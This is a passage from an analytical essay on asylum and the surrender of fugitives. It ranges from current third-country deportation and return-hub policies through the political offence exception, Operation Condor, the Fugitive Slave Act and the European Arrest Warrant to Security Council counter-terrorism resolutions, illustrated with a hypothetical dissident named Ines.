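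A federal judge in Boston ruled in February 2026 that people being deported to third countries must have notice and a chance to object. On 29 September the Supreme Court suspended his ruling and set argument for December, with three justices dissenting. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons and asks the parties to address, among other things, whether the deportation policy is lawful. The government argues that some people, including serious criminals, would otherwise stay indefinitely because their own countries won't take them. WVIA's *U.S. Supreme Court sides with Trump administration in third-country deportations* (2026) quotes the migrants' lawyers, who say that some deportees have suffered chain refoulement to countries "from which the United States had already granted them protection".

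### Camps and return hubs abroad

Australia pioneered another method in 2001, sending people who arrive by boat to a Pacific state such as Nauru, which holds them while officials decide their claims. Since 2013 Australia has also refused to settle those found to be refugees. Italy has an agreement with Albania to use centres there to screen people it intercepts at sea, but Italian judges have repeatedly blocked the plan.

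The newest European version concerns people whose asylum claims have failed. The EU's Return Regulation permits "return hubs", centres in non-EU countries to which a member state may send people it has ordered to leave. The European Parliament passed it on 17 June 2026 by 418 votes to 218, ministers gave final approval on 1 October, and it came into force on 16 October (Castellaneta, 2026, *The Return Regulation comes into force today*). Member states may open hubs immediately, while many of the other rules apply a year later. Governments may also send families with children there, which the original proposal had ruled out, according to *European Parliament approval of the Return Regulation* by ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations.

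A member state may make a hub agreement only with a country that respects human rights and non-refoulement, according to ABC Color's *La UE aprueba el reglamento que permite crear centros para migrantes* (2026). How well this condition protects people depends on how it is checked. In *The Regulation of Shame*, the legal consultant Majcher (2026) objects that an order to leave need not name a destination, and that officials may rely on an earlier assessment of the risk. A person could then lose a case about the risk in one country and, close to departure, have to argue about the risk in another.

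Hubs can harm refugees even if everyone in them has already been refused protection, because first decisions are often wrong. In Britain, between 36 and 40 per cent of refusals decided on appeal were overturned in each quarter from April 2025 to March 2026, according to UNHCR figures in the Electronic Immigration Network's *UNHCR publishes detailed observations raising concerns over the Immigration and Asylum Bill*. The error rate for all refusals may be lower, since people with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal. It is still high enough that a hub would be likely to receive some refugees unless everyone sent there had first had a proper appeal.

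### Shorter protection in Britain

Britain is also trying to deter refugees by offering less to those who get in. Since March 2026 it has given newly recognised refugees permission to stay for 30 months instead of five years. They may have to return if their country is safe when the permission expires. The Immigration and Asylum Bill would create a single "core protection" status on this model. Business Standard's *UK passes Immigration Bill* reports that the House of Commons passed it by 290 votes to 94 in November. The House of Lords is now considering it.

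On 2 November the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced how long refugees must wait before they can settle permanently. London Loves Business gives the periods in *'What took a year to build, dismantled in 12 short minutes'*.

| How the refugee came | Wait before settlement |
| --- | --- |
| Approved safe and legal route | 5 years |
| Another route, without illegal entry | 20 years |
| Illegal entry, including by small boat | Up to 30 years |

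Refugees who work or study can take ten years off the longer periods, but a person who crossed the Channel in a dinghy could still need twelve consecutive permits before she could settle. An extra decade of insecurity looks much like the kind of penalty for illegal entry that Article 31 of the Refugee Convention forbids. The government can reply that most of these refugees came through France, not directly from danger, and that the Convention does not entitle them to settlement.

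The Refugee Council, a British charity, estimates that the system would require 1.4 million extra reviews over ten years, at a cost of about £992 million. London Loves Business' *Mahmood's asylum overhaul could cost taxpayers £1.5bn* reports that the government disputes the charity's assumptions.

Britain also resumed its refugee resettlement scheme in September 2026 and is adding places that communities, universities and employers will sponsor. Eastern Eye's *Shabana Mahmood reopens UK refugee scheme* reports that the scheme will start with hundreds of people and may grow to the low thousands as boat crossings fall.

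### The restrictionists' case and the replies

In September 2025 the United States began a campaign to change the international rules on asylum. At an event beside the UN General Assembly, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called asylum "a huge loophole in our migration laws", according to Hansler's *Trump administration says the global asylum system is broken*. He wanted states to decide who enters and for how long, refugees to go home once it was safe, and asylum seekers to no longer choose their country of asylum. A year later the American deputy representative told the Security Council that UNHCR's main priority should be to keep economic migrants from using the asylum system, as EFE's *EE.UU. apuesta en ONU por el fin del desplazamiento forzado* reports.

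The argument about abuse has force. When a decision takes years, a person with a hopeless claim can live and work in the host country while she waits. American immigration courts have some 2.4 million asylum applications pending, and the administration says earlier governments released most applicants because they had nowhere to hold them. People often stay even after they are refused. Ireland's justice minister, quoted by the Greek news site Enikos, said about two in three people ordered to leave the EU do not go. If asylum in practice becomes a general route to residence, voters have reason to think their government has lost control of immigration, and they may stop supporting protection for anyone.

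In *To save the asylum system, reform it*, Barham Salih, the head of UNHCR, concedes much of this. He calls public frustration understandable and wants quick decisions followed by the lawful return of people who do not qualify. He blames underfunded administration rather than the Convention, which gives governments the test for telling refugees from other migrants. This is a good answer to the complaint about abuse, because a fast and fair hearing would remove most of the benefit of a false claim. But such hearings cost money, and closing the border is quicker for a government that wants lower numbers within a year.

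Landau also argued that someone who crosses a dozen countries is no longer escaping immediate danger. The Convention partly supports this view, since Article 31 protects only refugees who come directly, and Refugees International, an advocacy group, agrees that nobody has a right to asylum in a particular country. But no article of the Convention requires a refugee to apply in the first safe country she reaches. Under such a rule, the countries next to a war would have to keep nearly all the refugees. Salih accepts transfers to a safe third country if refugees will have full protection there. In *75 Years on, as Conflicts, Persecution Persist Worldwide, Secretary-General Urges Renewing Commitment*, however, UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls on states to reject policies that "externalize protection responsibilities" or make protection depend on how a person arrived.

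The restrictionists' best legal argument is for temporary status, because the Convention itself allows refugee status to end when the danger ends. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International, replied to Landau that people forced home too early will not stay there. The protection that temporary status offers then depends on who decides that a country is safe. Associated Press' *State Department reports downplay the dangers* (2026) says that official American reports understate the dangers in countries that asylum seekers are fleeing. A government that wants returns has a motive to describe Orsa as safe, and a refugee whose status is reviewed every 30 months would be exposed to that motive at each review.

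In *The Rights of Others* (2004), the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib addresses the claim that sovereignty includes the right to keep people out. She defends borders that are porous but not open. She argues that refugees have a claim to first admission, and that a democracy may then set conditions for full membership as long as it doesn't exclude them from it permanently. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that a state may turn a stranger away only if doing so will not destroy him. In a 2020 essay on the future of the Refugee Convention, she argues that states evade the Convention by manipulating territory. They stop refugees on the high seas or declare that parts of their own territory don't count for asylum purposes, while refugees' rights still depend on where they are.

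Restrictionists can answer that without some limit on the duty, a rich state would be responsible for everyone its policies affect. Limiting the duty to people under a state's control is workable, and the European Court of Human Rights used that limit in *Hirsi*. Its weakness is that a government can pay someone else to exercise the control, as Italy did in Libya.

### The openings that remain

Nearly 70 per cent of the world's refugees live in low- and middle-income countries, according to Associated Press' *6 refugees speak out as UN-backed treaty to help people fleeing war* (2026). There are 41.6 million refugees in total, so more than 12 million live in high-income countries, and the present restrictions are therefore not a general refusal to accept refugees.

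But many of those 12 million are Ukrainians, and their case shows how much reaching protection depends on being able to travel legally. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without visas when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, so airlines had no reason to refuse them and they did not need smugglers. EU governments chose to admit them quickly and gave them temporary protection as a group, which more than four million now have. The same governments require visas from Syrians, Afghans and Sudanese.

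The United States has come closest to shutting refugees out altogether. Its immigration judges granted asylum in 46 per cent of the cases they decided in fiscal year 2024, 24 per cent in 2025 and about 9 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Syracuse University figures cited in *EEUU apuesta en la ONU por el fin del desplazamiento forzado* (Diario Las Américas). The mix of cases may have changed, but weaker claims alone cannot explain a fall of four-fifths in two years. WKYU reports that the administration dismissed more than 170 immigration judges and boasted that their replacements granted asylum less often. The United States also caps the number of refugees resettled from abroad at 7,500 a year, the lowest ceiling on record.

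Refusal can also spread from rich countries to poor ones, as it spread between neighbours in 1938. Reuters' *Jolie, Blanchett appeal for refugee protections as UN convention turns 75* reports that UNHCR's available funding fell by roughly 30 per cent in 2025. Uganda, which hosts more refugees than any other African country, cited shrinking aid when it announced it would stop granting refugee status to Eritreans, Somalis and Ethiopians. Most refugees go first to a country like Uganda, so restrictions there could do more harm than any British or American rule.

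People who can walk to a neighbouring country still have a fair chance of getting in, but those who need a plane or a boat usually have a poor one. Juan Carlos Arce, a Nicaraguan human rights lawyer, fled on foot to Costa Rica in 2018 and received asylum. Attackers then targeted Nicaraguan exiles there and killed some of them. In 2025 a UN resettlement programme moved him to Barcelona. He could make that journey because Spain had agreed in advance to take him.

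## How states agree to hand people back

Once Ines is in Velm, Orsa can recover her only if Velm cooperates or chooses not to intervene. Some hosts hand over a fugitive in exchange for a favour, as the Chians did when they gave the rebel Pactyes to Persia. Many more agree by treaty to surrender fugitives before anyone knows who will be requested. Some need no persuading because their own police want the same people locked up.

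### The political offence exception

Most governments want fugitives such as murderers and swindlers returned, and they sign extradition treaties because each has to hand over the other's fugitives to recover its own. A government that also wants to shelter dissidents has to write that protection into the treaty. Belgium required this in 1833, three years after winning independence by revolt. Article 6 of the *Loi sur les extraditions* (1833) let the government sign an extradition treaty only if the treaty barred prosecution of extradited people for any earlier political offence or any act connected with one. Lawyers call this protection the political offence exception. Jansson (2020), in *Terrorism, Criminal Law and Politics*, finds it in the vast majority of Western extradition treaties since 1834.

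Treason, sedition and spying harm the state alone, so courts usually accept them as political without much inquiry. If Orsa had kept to its original charge of sedition, Velm's judges could have quickly refused the request. Ordinary crimes with a political purpose are harder to classify. An English court set a test for them in *In re Castioni* (1891), after a man shot dead a member of a Swiss cantonal government during an attack on its arsenal and palace. The judges refused to return him because he had fired during an uprising and to further it. Three years later, the court applied the same test to Théodule Meunier, an anarchist who had bombed a Paris café, and allowed his return. It reasoned that he belonged to no party trying to take over the government, since anarchists opposed all governments.

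Extradition can depend on where the uprising is. Britain wanted William Quinn, an American member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), for murdering a policeman in London in 1975 and for conspiring to cause explosions. Reinhardt (1986), the appeal judge, explains in his opinion, *Quinn v. Robinson*, that an American court must first check that the treaty covers the offence, that both countries treat the conduct as a crime, and that there is enough evidence to justify a trial. The court then considers whether the exception applies.

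The magistrate who first heard Quinn's case accepted that there was an uprising in the United Kingdom, but did not accept that Quinn had committed these crimes as part of it. A district judge disagreed and blocked the extradition. The appeal court allowed extradition for the murder because it treated Northern Ireland, where the uprising was, separately from England, where the policeman died. One of the three judges dissented on that point.

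This test would do little for Ines, because it requires a violent disturbance and Orsa is quiet. Reinhardt mentions an earlier case in which an American court denied the exception to a man named Sindona, wanted abroad for fraudulent bankruptcy, because there was no disturbance that his fraud could have been part of. So a gunman in a rebellion may qualify when a printer facing an invented tax charge does not, unless she can prove her government's real motive. Another rule, called specialty, would forbid Orsa to try Ines for anything except the fraud she is charged with. But she would be in an Orsan prison by then, and if Orsa broke its promise, Velm could only protest.

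Governments began to narrow the exception for political offences within a generation. In the 1850s France asked Belgium for a man accused of trying to blow up Napoleon III's train, and the Belgian parliament considered an amendment under which murdering a foreign head of government, or a member of his family, would not count as a political offence. In his committee report, *Disposition additionnelle à l'art. 6 de la loi du 1er octobre 1833* (1856), Orts recalled a colleague's remark that extradition had never been well received in Belgium. Parliament passed the amendment anyway, and the rule has been part of Belgian law since.

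Jansson finds few other limits on the exception until the 1970s, when hijackings and bombings made it seem to permit such violence. A European convention of 1977 removed many violent crimes from the exception. So did a 1985 treaty between the United States and Britain, which the two governments negotiated after American courts had refused to return several IRA men. In exchange, the 1985 treaty let a judge refuse a request whose real purpose was to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality or political opinions.

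This rule is better for Ines than the old one because it depends on why Orsa wants her. But a judge can apply it in her favour only by finding that a friendly government is lying. Jansson would keep the exception for dissidents and exclude violent terrorists under an agreed international definition. That would work if governments applied the definition honestly, but in November 2025 Thailand returned an activist to Vietnam, where he faced terrorism charges for what looks like peaceful campaigning.

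Belgium, which invented the exception, also limits it in its own law. A later amendment lets the government hand people over to its allies in a war if they are wanted there for crimes against the state's external security.

### Police with a common enemy

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist, fled Germany in 1933 and lived in Paris as a refugee. In *The Decline of the Nation-State*, a chapter of her 1951 book on totalitarianism, she writes that persecutors were able to "impose their standard of values even upon their opponents". People whom Germany had called undesirable became undesirable wherever they arrived, even in countries that opposed Germany, because they came without money, papers or a government to speak for them.

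Western governments had no law for these refugees, so they left them to the police, who could jail and expel them without going to court. According to Arendt, the police made their own arrangements abroad. They took information from the Gestapo, the German secret police, as willingly as from Soviet agents, and French officers were never on better terms with the Gestapo than under Léon Blum, whose government was firmly anti-German. When Germany later occupied these countries, their police put up little resistance, which Arendt attributes partly to the habits they had formed while ruling over refugees.

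Her account of the Blum years is closer to a witness's testimony than to archival history, and should be weighed as such. But it points to a problem that a treaty cannot fix. Even if Velm's ministers detest Orsa, an inspector in Velm's aliens office who has Ines's address may still answer Orsa's letters.

### Operation Condor

In South America, the governments themselves took part in handing exiles back. Argentina had been the region's main haven since May 1973, when the Peronists returned to power and opponents of the neighbouring military regimes began to arrive. By 1976 UNHCR estimated that the country had 15,000 foreign political exiles, two-thirds of them Chilean. On 24 March the Argentine army seized power, leaving the exiles under the rule of officers who saw them the same way as the regimes they had fled.

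Four months earlier, secret police chiefs had met in Santiago at Chile's invitation. The agenda proposed "something similar to INTERPOL", but aimed at subversion (National Security Archive, 2025). Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay agreed to identify, track, capture and eliminate left-wing opponents, and named the system Condor after Chile's national bird. Brazil joined in 1976, and Peru and Ecuador later.

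The members set up a joint data bank and planned a unit that would kill people in Europe from a shared target list. The CIA obtained the unit's rules, which required each country to contribute $10,000 and pay dues of $200 a month, and allowed an agent to claim $1,000 for clothes on his first mission.

Refugee status did not stop the killings in Buenos Aires. *Uruguayos desaparecidos en Argentina* (1985), a report by Madres y Familiares de Detenidos Desaparecidos, a group of relatives of the disappeared, describes how kidnappers took Telba Juárez, a teacher and political refugee, from her house on 17 April 1976. Two days later her body lay in a city street with five bullet wounds. In May kidnappers took four more Uruguayan refugees, including the former legislators Zelmar Michelini and Héctor Gutiérrez Ruiz, and left their tortured bodies in a car. *Coordinacion represiva* (1982), by the Argentine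 human rights organisation CELS, says that some of the Uruguayans who disappeared in Argentina were under UNHCR's protection and that some had visas to leave for another country.

On 9 June ten armed men broke into the office of the Catholic commission that handled refugees' cases and stole most of its records, including cards with names and addresses. Refugees had given the commission their addresses to get help, and whoever held the files could now find them. Within three days, according to the National Security Archive, security forces had kidnapped 24 Chileans and Uruguayans, whom they released after beatings and threats.

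American diplomats were slow to believe that the governments were acting together. In July, the State Department's secret report *South America* (1976) recorded that the 24 had recognised Chileans and Uruguayans among their interrogators, but it called the evidence for a joint murder programme inconclusive, partly because the attacks were happening only in Argentina. In early August the department's head of Latin American affairs, Harry Shlaudeman, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the governments had set up Condor to find and kill terrorists at home and in Europe. He added that their idea of subversion included "nearly anyone who opposes government policy".

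Lessa's *Database on South America's Transnational Human Rights Violations* lists 805 confirmed victims between August 1969 and February 1981, so it includes cases from before Condor existed. It counts a case if two countries exchanged information about the victim, if foreign agents took part, or if the captors forcibly returned the victim to their own country. Of the 805 victims, 384 were Uruguayan, and 367 of the cases were murders or enforced disappearances. *Transnational Repression*, by the American journalist Dinges, separately lists 654 victims, 294 of them Uruguayan. In both counts, about seven in ten of the crimes or arrests took place in Argentina, where most of the exiles had gone for safety.

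In one of the last operations, in June 1980, the Peruvian military government helped Argentine agents kidnap four Argentine exiles in Lima. An Argentine intelligence source told an American official that Peru would expel the exiles to Bolivia, which would then expel them to Argentina. On paper these would have looked like two ordinary deportations, but the source said the exiles would be interrogated in Argentina and "permanently disappeared".

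Argentina was as sovereign as any state during these years and took no orders from Uruguay, but its generals chose to help their neighbours. The third condition of refuge, an independent host, therefore has to cover the host's own aims as well as its freedom from other states' orders. Exiles who had left the region were safer. Only 16 of Lessa's 805 cases took place outside South America, although Chilean agents murdered the former ambassador Orlando Letelier and his colleague Ronni Moffitt in Washington in 1976. The CIA had also warned the French authorities about planned killings in Paris.

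### Exiles pursued abroad today

Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, count physical attacks by governments on their critics abroad. They wrote the report for Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights. They recorded 126 incidents in 2025, which brought the total since 2014 to 1,375, and have now identified at least 54 governments as perpetrators. The drop from 160 incidents in 2024 is weak evidence of improvement, since abductions and quiet deportations are easy to miss.

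Of the 126 incidents, 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations. A host country's own officials normally carry out both, so in roughly three out of four cases the pursuing government got what it wanted through the country where the exile was living.

In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than ten years, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said that sending them back helped his country avoid "retaliation from China", the same reasoning Cyme applied to Persia. The fourth condition, a host able to resist pressure, was not met. In East Africa, the governments of Kenya and Uganda had more of a common interest. Kenya admitted in 2025 that its police had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition leader Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, and defended this by citing its national interest and its trade with Uganda.

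A government can also use Interpol to ask police in 196 countries to look for someone. Interpol forbids political requests but generally presumes that what a member submits is reasonable. It has 45 people reviewing more than 10,000 wanted notices a year. El Salvador obtained notices against two human rights lawyers living in Spain. Interpol later withdrew the notices as political, but the lawyers still had to fight extradition before Spain gave them asylum in 2026.

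Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan say that democracies rarely help foreign security services directly, but do return dissidents through their immigration systems. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival. A legal aid group says that American officials also let Iranian consular staff visit detained asylum-seekers before deporting dozens of people to Iran. The officials may only have wanted travel papers from the consulate, but Iran still learned from the visits who was about to arrive.

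### The Fugitive Slave Clause

The members of a union keep their own laws and police but may bind themselves permanently to hand people back to one another. The United States did this in 1787. Slavery rested on state law, so an enslaved person who escaped to a state without it had some hope of freedom there. English judges had encouraged this idea in 1772 by ruling that a master could not force James Somerset, an enslaved man he had brought to England, onto a ship for Jamaica.

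Under the US Constitution, anyone "held to Service or Labour" in one state who escaped to another did not become free under the second state's laws, but had to be "delivered up" to the claimant. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney told the South Carolina legislature that slaveholders could now recover people who took refuge anywhere in America, "which is a right we had not before". The clause before the fugitive slave clause required states to surrender anyone charged with "Treason, Felony, or other Crime", so American states had no political offence exception among themselves, even for treason.

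*Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) limited how far a free state could protect people who reached it. Margaret Morgan was the child of enslaved parents in Maryland whose owner had let them live as free people. She married a free Black man and moved to Pennsylvania in 1832. Five years later, Edward Prigg and three other men came to take her back on behalf of the owner's heir. When a local magistrate would not authorise her removal, they took her and her children, at least one of whom was born in Pennsylvania, to Maryland anyway. Pennsylvania convicted Prigg of kidnapping, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Joseph Story held that the Constitution let owners seize fugitives in any state and that no state could hinder them with its own procedures.

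Story also held that enforcement was the federal government's job, so states did not have to provide officers for it. Several northern states promptly forbade their officials to help and barred slave-catchers from using their jails.

Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which bypassed the states. Federal commissioners decided each claim without a jury, and the accused person could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 if he sent the person south and $5 if he did not, a difference that supporters attributed to extra paperwork. Marshals could order bystanders to help, and anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Free Black people were also in danger, because they were not allowed to contradict sworn papers that a claimant brought from his own state.

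Defenders of the Act said that the South would never have joined the Union without a promise that fugitives would be surrendered, and that a state could not keep the benefits of the bargain while refusing to carry it out. Story had said much the same about the clause. Historians doubt the first part, because the convention adopted the clause late and with little debate. The second part fairly describes a binding promise. This promise was so dangerous because it bound Massachusetts to respect Virginia's law before anyone could know who would be claimed under it.

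Many Northerners resisted the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. In February 1851 a crowd pulled Shadrach Minkins out of a Boston courtroom, and he escaped to Montreal. Three years later the federal government needed troops to get Anthony Burns through the same city to a ship bound for Virginia. Wisconsin's highest court declared the Act unconstitutional, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 1859. The historian Stanley Campbell found that federal commissioners sent back the great majority of the people brought before them. Northern states could make surrender slow, expensive and embarrassing, but they had no lawful way to refuse it.

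To be safe, fugitives therefore had to leave the Union. Estimates of how many Black Americans had reached Canada by 1860 range from about 20,000 to 40,000. Britain had abolished slavery there in 1834, and its 1842 extradition treaty with the United States covered crimes such as murder, arson and robbery but not escape from slavery. Slaveholders could still find another charge, as Orsa did against Ines. Shortly before the treaty, Canada had returned Nelson Hackett to Arkansas for stealing a horse, a saddle, a coat and a watch during his escape, and his owner got him back.

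The treaty was strained by the case of John Anderson, who had killed a man in Missouri in 1853 while resisting capture. Missouri law allowed the man to seize him as a runaway slave. Nobody had that right in Canada, so a Canadian jury might have called the killing self-defence. A Toronto court nevertheless ruled by two votes to one in December 1860 that Anderson must go back. After an outcry in Canada and Britain, another Canadian court freed him in February 1861 because the arrest warrant was defective, and the United States could not overrule that decision.

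### Asylum and arrest inside the European Union

Citizens of the European Union may enter any other member state and, subject to modest requirements, live there. This gives someone in trouble with their own government exit, entry and a lawful status. But the member states have agreed to treat one another as safe countries, which weakens the third condition.

In the 1990s Spain was angry that Belgium had considered asylum claims from a couple suspected of helping ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, and pressed for a protocol to the EU treaties, which took effect in 1999. The protocol limits when a member state may consider an asylum claim from another member's citizen. A state may do so if the citizen's own country has suspended some of its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, or if the EU has opened or completed a procedure against that country for endangering the Union's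 basic values. Otherwise a state may take up a claim only on its own initiative, and must inform the other members and start from the presumption that the claim is manifestly unfounded.

Critics answered that the Refugee Convention makes no exception for citizens of democracies and forbids discrimination by country of origin. Belgium declared that it would keep examining every claim individually, which the protocol allows. The protocol's defenders can say that an EU citizen in danger has courts at home, a court in Strasbourg and 26 other countries to live in. That is enough for most people, but it was not enough for Roma from Hungary and the Czech Republic who fled racist violence, hundreds of whom Canada has recognised as refugees.

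Powerful people can also use the opening for individual claims. In December 2024 Hungary gave asylum to Marcin Romanowski, a former Polish deputy justice minister whom Poland wanted for allegedly misusing public money. He said the new Polish government was persecuting him, and Poland said Hungary was shielding a political ally. The protocol cannot settle which side was right, because it leaves that judgment to the host state, as asylum law always has.

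The European Arrest Warrant, in use since 2004, governs surrender between EU member states. Extradition between European states could be very slow. Britain took ten years to send France a man wanted for the 1995 Paris metro bombings. Under the warrant, Italy returned a suspect in the failed London bombings of July 2005 within two months. A court in one member state asks a court in another to hand over a person, and ministers have no say. For 32 kinds of serious offence, including terrorism, fraud and corruption, the second court does not check whether the act would be a crime under its own law. There is no exception for political offences, although the preamble says that a court may refuse a warrant if there are objective reasons to think it was issued to punish someone for their opinions.

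Carles Puigdemont, the president of Catalonia, held an independence referendum in October 2017 that Spain's constitutional court had forbidden. He went to Belgium, and in March 2018 German police arrested him on a Spanish warrant for rebellion and misuse of public funds. Rebellion is not among the 32 offences, so a court in Schleswig-Holstein compared the two countries' laws. It found that the nearest German crime required more violence than there had been in Catalonia. In July it agreed to surrender him for misuse of funds alone. Under the rule of specialty, Spain could then have tried him only for that offence, and the Spanish judge withdrew the warrant.

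Nine Catalan leaders who had stayed in Spain received prison sentences of nine to thirteen years, and the Spanish government pardoned them in 2021. The German judges had seen no sign of political persecution in Puigdemont's case. He kept his freedom because German and Spanish law defined the crime differently, and he would have lost that protection if rebellion had been on the list of offences exempt from this comparison.

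Later that month the EU's Court of Justice considered surrender to a state whose courts may no longer be fair. Ireland had arrested a Polish man, LM, on Polish warrants for drug trafficking. An Irish judge hesitated to surrender him because Poland's government had been taking control of the judiciary. In *LM* (2018) the Court of Justice told her to decide first whether the weaknesses of the Polish courts created a real risk of an unfair trial. If they did, she had to examine whether LM himself ran that risk, given his situation and the charge against him. She found the weaknesses but did not find that LM himself was at risk, and ordered his surrender.

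The second step exists for a good reason. If an Irish court could refuse every Polish warrant, any Polish burglar could avoid prosecution by moving to Dublin, even though a government that puts pressure on judges probably doesn't bother to do so in burglary cases. The objection is that independence is a property of the judiciary as a whole. A defendant can't show in advance which judge the government will pressure, and the government won't tell him. A well-known opponent of the government can meet the test more easily than someone whose quarrel with it is unknown, such as a printer in a provincial town.

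The other governments can suspend all surrenders to a member state only after unanimously finding that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. For years Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other.

### Trust in another state's courts

Velm's court can't try Ines's case itself. If it hands her over, it relies on Orsa's judges to do justice, and each surrender agreement limits how far the court may question whether they will.

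| Arrangement | Who decides | Must the act be a crime in the host state? | Main protection against an unjust request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical extradition treaty | A court, then usually a minister | Yes | Political offence exception, often narrowed for violence |
| Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 | A federal commissioner | No | None |
| European Arrest Warrant | A court | Not for 32 kinds of serious offence | Refusal for a real risk to basic rights |

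Surrender is good where the trust between states is deserved, and Beccaria would have approved of the London bomber's quick return. Spain and Germany had reason to rely on each other in most cases. All EU members have also promised to obey the European Convention on Human Rights, whereas the American states agreed on surrender while disagreeing about whether a human being could be property. A Boston commissioner knew what Virginia would do to Anthony Burns, but the Constitution required him to treat that as a matter for Virginia.

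An agreement to hand people back can also become dangerous when a government changes. Poland's courts were in worse order when the Irish judge examined them in 2018 than when the arrest warrant began in 2004, but the warrant still worked the same way. Argentina changed faster, and exiles there needed to leave before anyone had drafted an agreement. The Condor services trusted one another completely because each could rely on its partners to do to a prisoner what it would have done itself. Trust between governments therefore doesn't show that a fugitive will be safe, unless the fugitive also has good reason to trust the government receiving them.

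Velm's judges therefore need the power to ask how Orsa will treat Ines, and to refuse to return her if it will treat her badly. If a treaty takes that power from them, she has to leave Velm before the request arrives, as Minkins left Boston for Montreal. Moving protected him because the American promise to surrender people did not apply in Canada, whereas an order from a global body would apply in both countries.

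## Asylum under the Security Council's counter-terrorism rules

The UN Security Council can bind almost every state with a single decision, because all 193 UN members agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent. The Charter requires nine votes for a decision and lets any permanent member veto it. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions or use force.

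If a Council decision conflicts with a treaty a state has signed, Article 103 of the UN Charter says that the state's duties under the Charter prevail over those in "any other international agreement". A Council order to surrender Ines would therefore outrank Velm's promise in the Refugee Convention not to return her. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council could also override the ban on torture, which most of them regard as a rule that no treaty can set aside.

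The Council is therefore the closest precedent for a single authority over one danger, including any future authority over AI. Since 1992 it has used these powers against terrorism, while states have kept control of most other matters. But it has no police, courts or border guards of its own, so it depends on states to carry out its orders.

### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. In November 1991 Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender them.

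Libya refused to hand over the suspects. *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), an order of the International Court of Justice, sets out Libya's reasons. Libya had no extradition treaty with Britain, and its own law forbade it to extradite Libyans. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, required it either to extradite the suspects or to submit the case to its own prosecutors, and Libya said it had submitted the case. This was a respectable legal argument, but accepting it would have left a government suspected of organising the bombing in charge of the investigation.

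On 3 March 1992 Libya asked the International Court of Justice to stop Britain from forcing it to hand the men over. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions, to begin on 15 April. On 14 April the Court rejected Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It held provisionally that the Council's resolution prevailed over the Montreal Convention because of Article 103 of the UN Charter. Four judges in the majority added that Libya had been entitled to refuse extradition until the Council intervened.

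Libya lost the treaty's protection within a month of going to court, but it still did not surrender the men. The sanctions cut its air links and arms supplies and, from 1993, froze some of its assets abroad. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country, but Britain and the United States rejected the offer for years.

Other governments eventually stopped supporting the sanctions. In June 1998 the African states decided to stop complying from September if Britain and the United States still refused a trial in a neutral country, according to the Organization of African Unity's *The Crisis Between the Great Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (1998). Flights for religious obligations and humanitarian emergencies would resume at once. A British minister replied, in Hansard (1998), that states had to uphold the authority of Council resolutions. But on 24 August Britain and the United States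 offered a trial in the Netherlands under Scots law, with three Scottish judges instead of a jury. *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015), a post on a specialist blog, attributes the offer to the African decision and similar ones by other international organisations. The timing supports this, though the offer also followed the International Court's ruling in February that it could hear Libya's case in full.

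The UN Security Council's *Security Council Welcomes Joint United Kingdom/United States Initiative* (1998) records that the Council endorsed the plan three days later and legally required Libya to surrender the two men to the Netherlands. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, travelled to Libya in December to settle its remaining political objections. His *Letter dated 5 April 1999 from the Secretary-General* (1999) reports that the two men reached the Netherlands that day on a UN aircraft. The Council then suspended the sanctions. In 2001 the Scottish judges convicted one of the men and acquitted the other.

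Neither of the Lockerbie suspects was a refugee, and the families of the 270 people killed had a strong claim to a trial. The case matters for asylum because the Council took away a state's legal right to refuse to surrender suspects. Libya could hold out long enough to get a trial in a neutral venue because it had oil and, in the end, the support of other governments. A small state sheltering one printer would probably have neither oil nor that support.

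### Resolution 1373

The Lockerbie orders concerned two named crimes. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, which gave every state permanent duties concerning terrorism in general. Paragraphs that begin with "Decides" are binding, while those that begin with "Calls upon" are requests.

| Subject | What states should do | Force |
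| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe haven | Deny it to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts | Binding |
| Trial | Bring people who take part in terrorism to justice | Binding |
| Movement | Stop terrorists with border controls and secure travel papers | Binding |
| Asylum screening | Check that an applicant has not taken part in terrorism before granting refugee status | Request |
| Extradition | Refuse to accept claims of political motivation as a ground against it | Request |

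A host state can deny safe haven without sending anyone back to a persecutor. For example, it can prosecute the suspect itself, which also satisfies its duty to bring terrorists to justice. Resolution 1373 did not suspend the Refugee Convention or the bans on torture, and it asked states to respect human rights when they screened asylum applicants. Chahal, the Sikh separatist whom Britain wanted to deport, would still have won his case at the European Court of Human Rights after the resolution.

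The request about extradition is less clear, because "political motivation" could refer to a bomber's claim that he acted for a political cause or to Ines's claim that Orsa wants her back for a political reason. If states rejected both claims, she would lose her best defence. The better reading is that only the bomber's claim fails. The same resolution urges states to join a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism, which abolishes the political offence exception for the crimes it covers but still lets a state refuse a request made to punish someone for their opinions.

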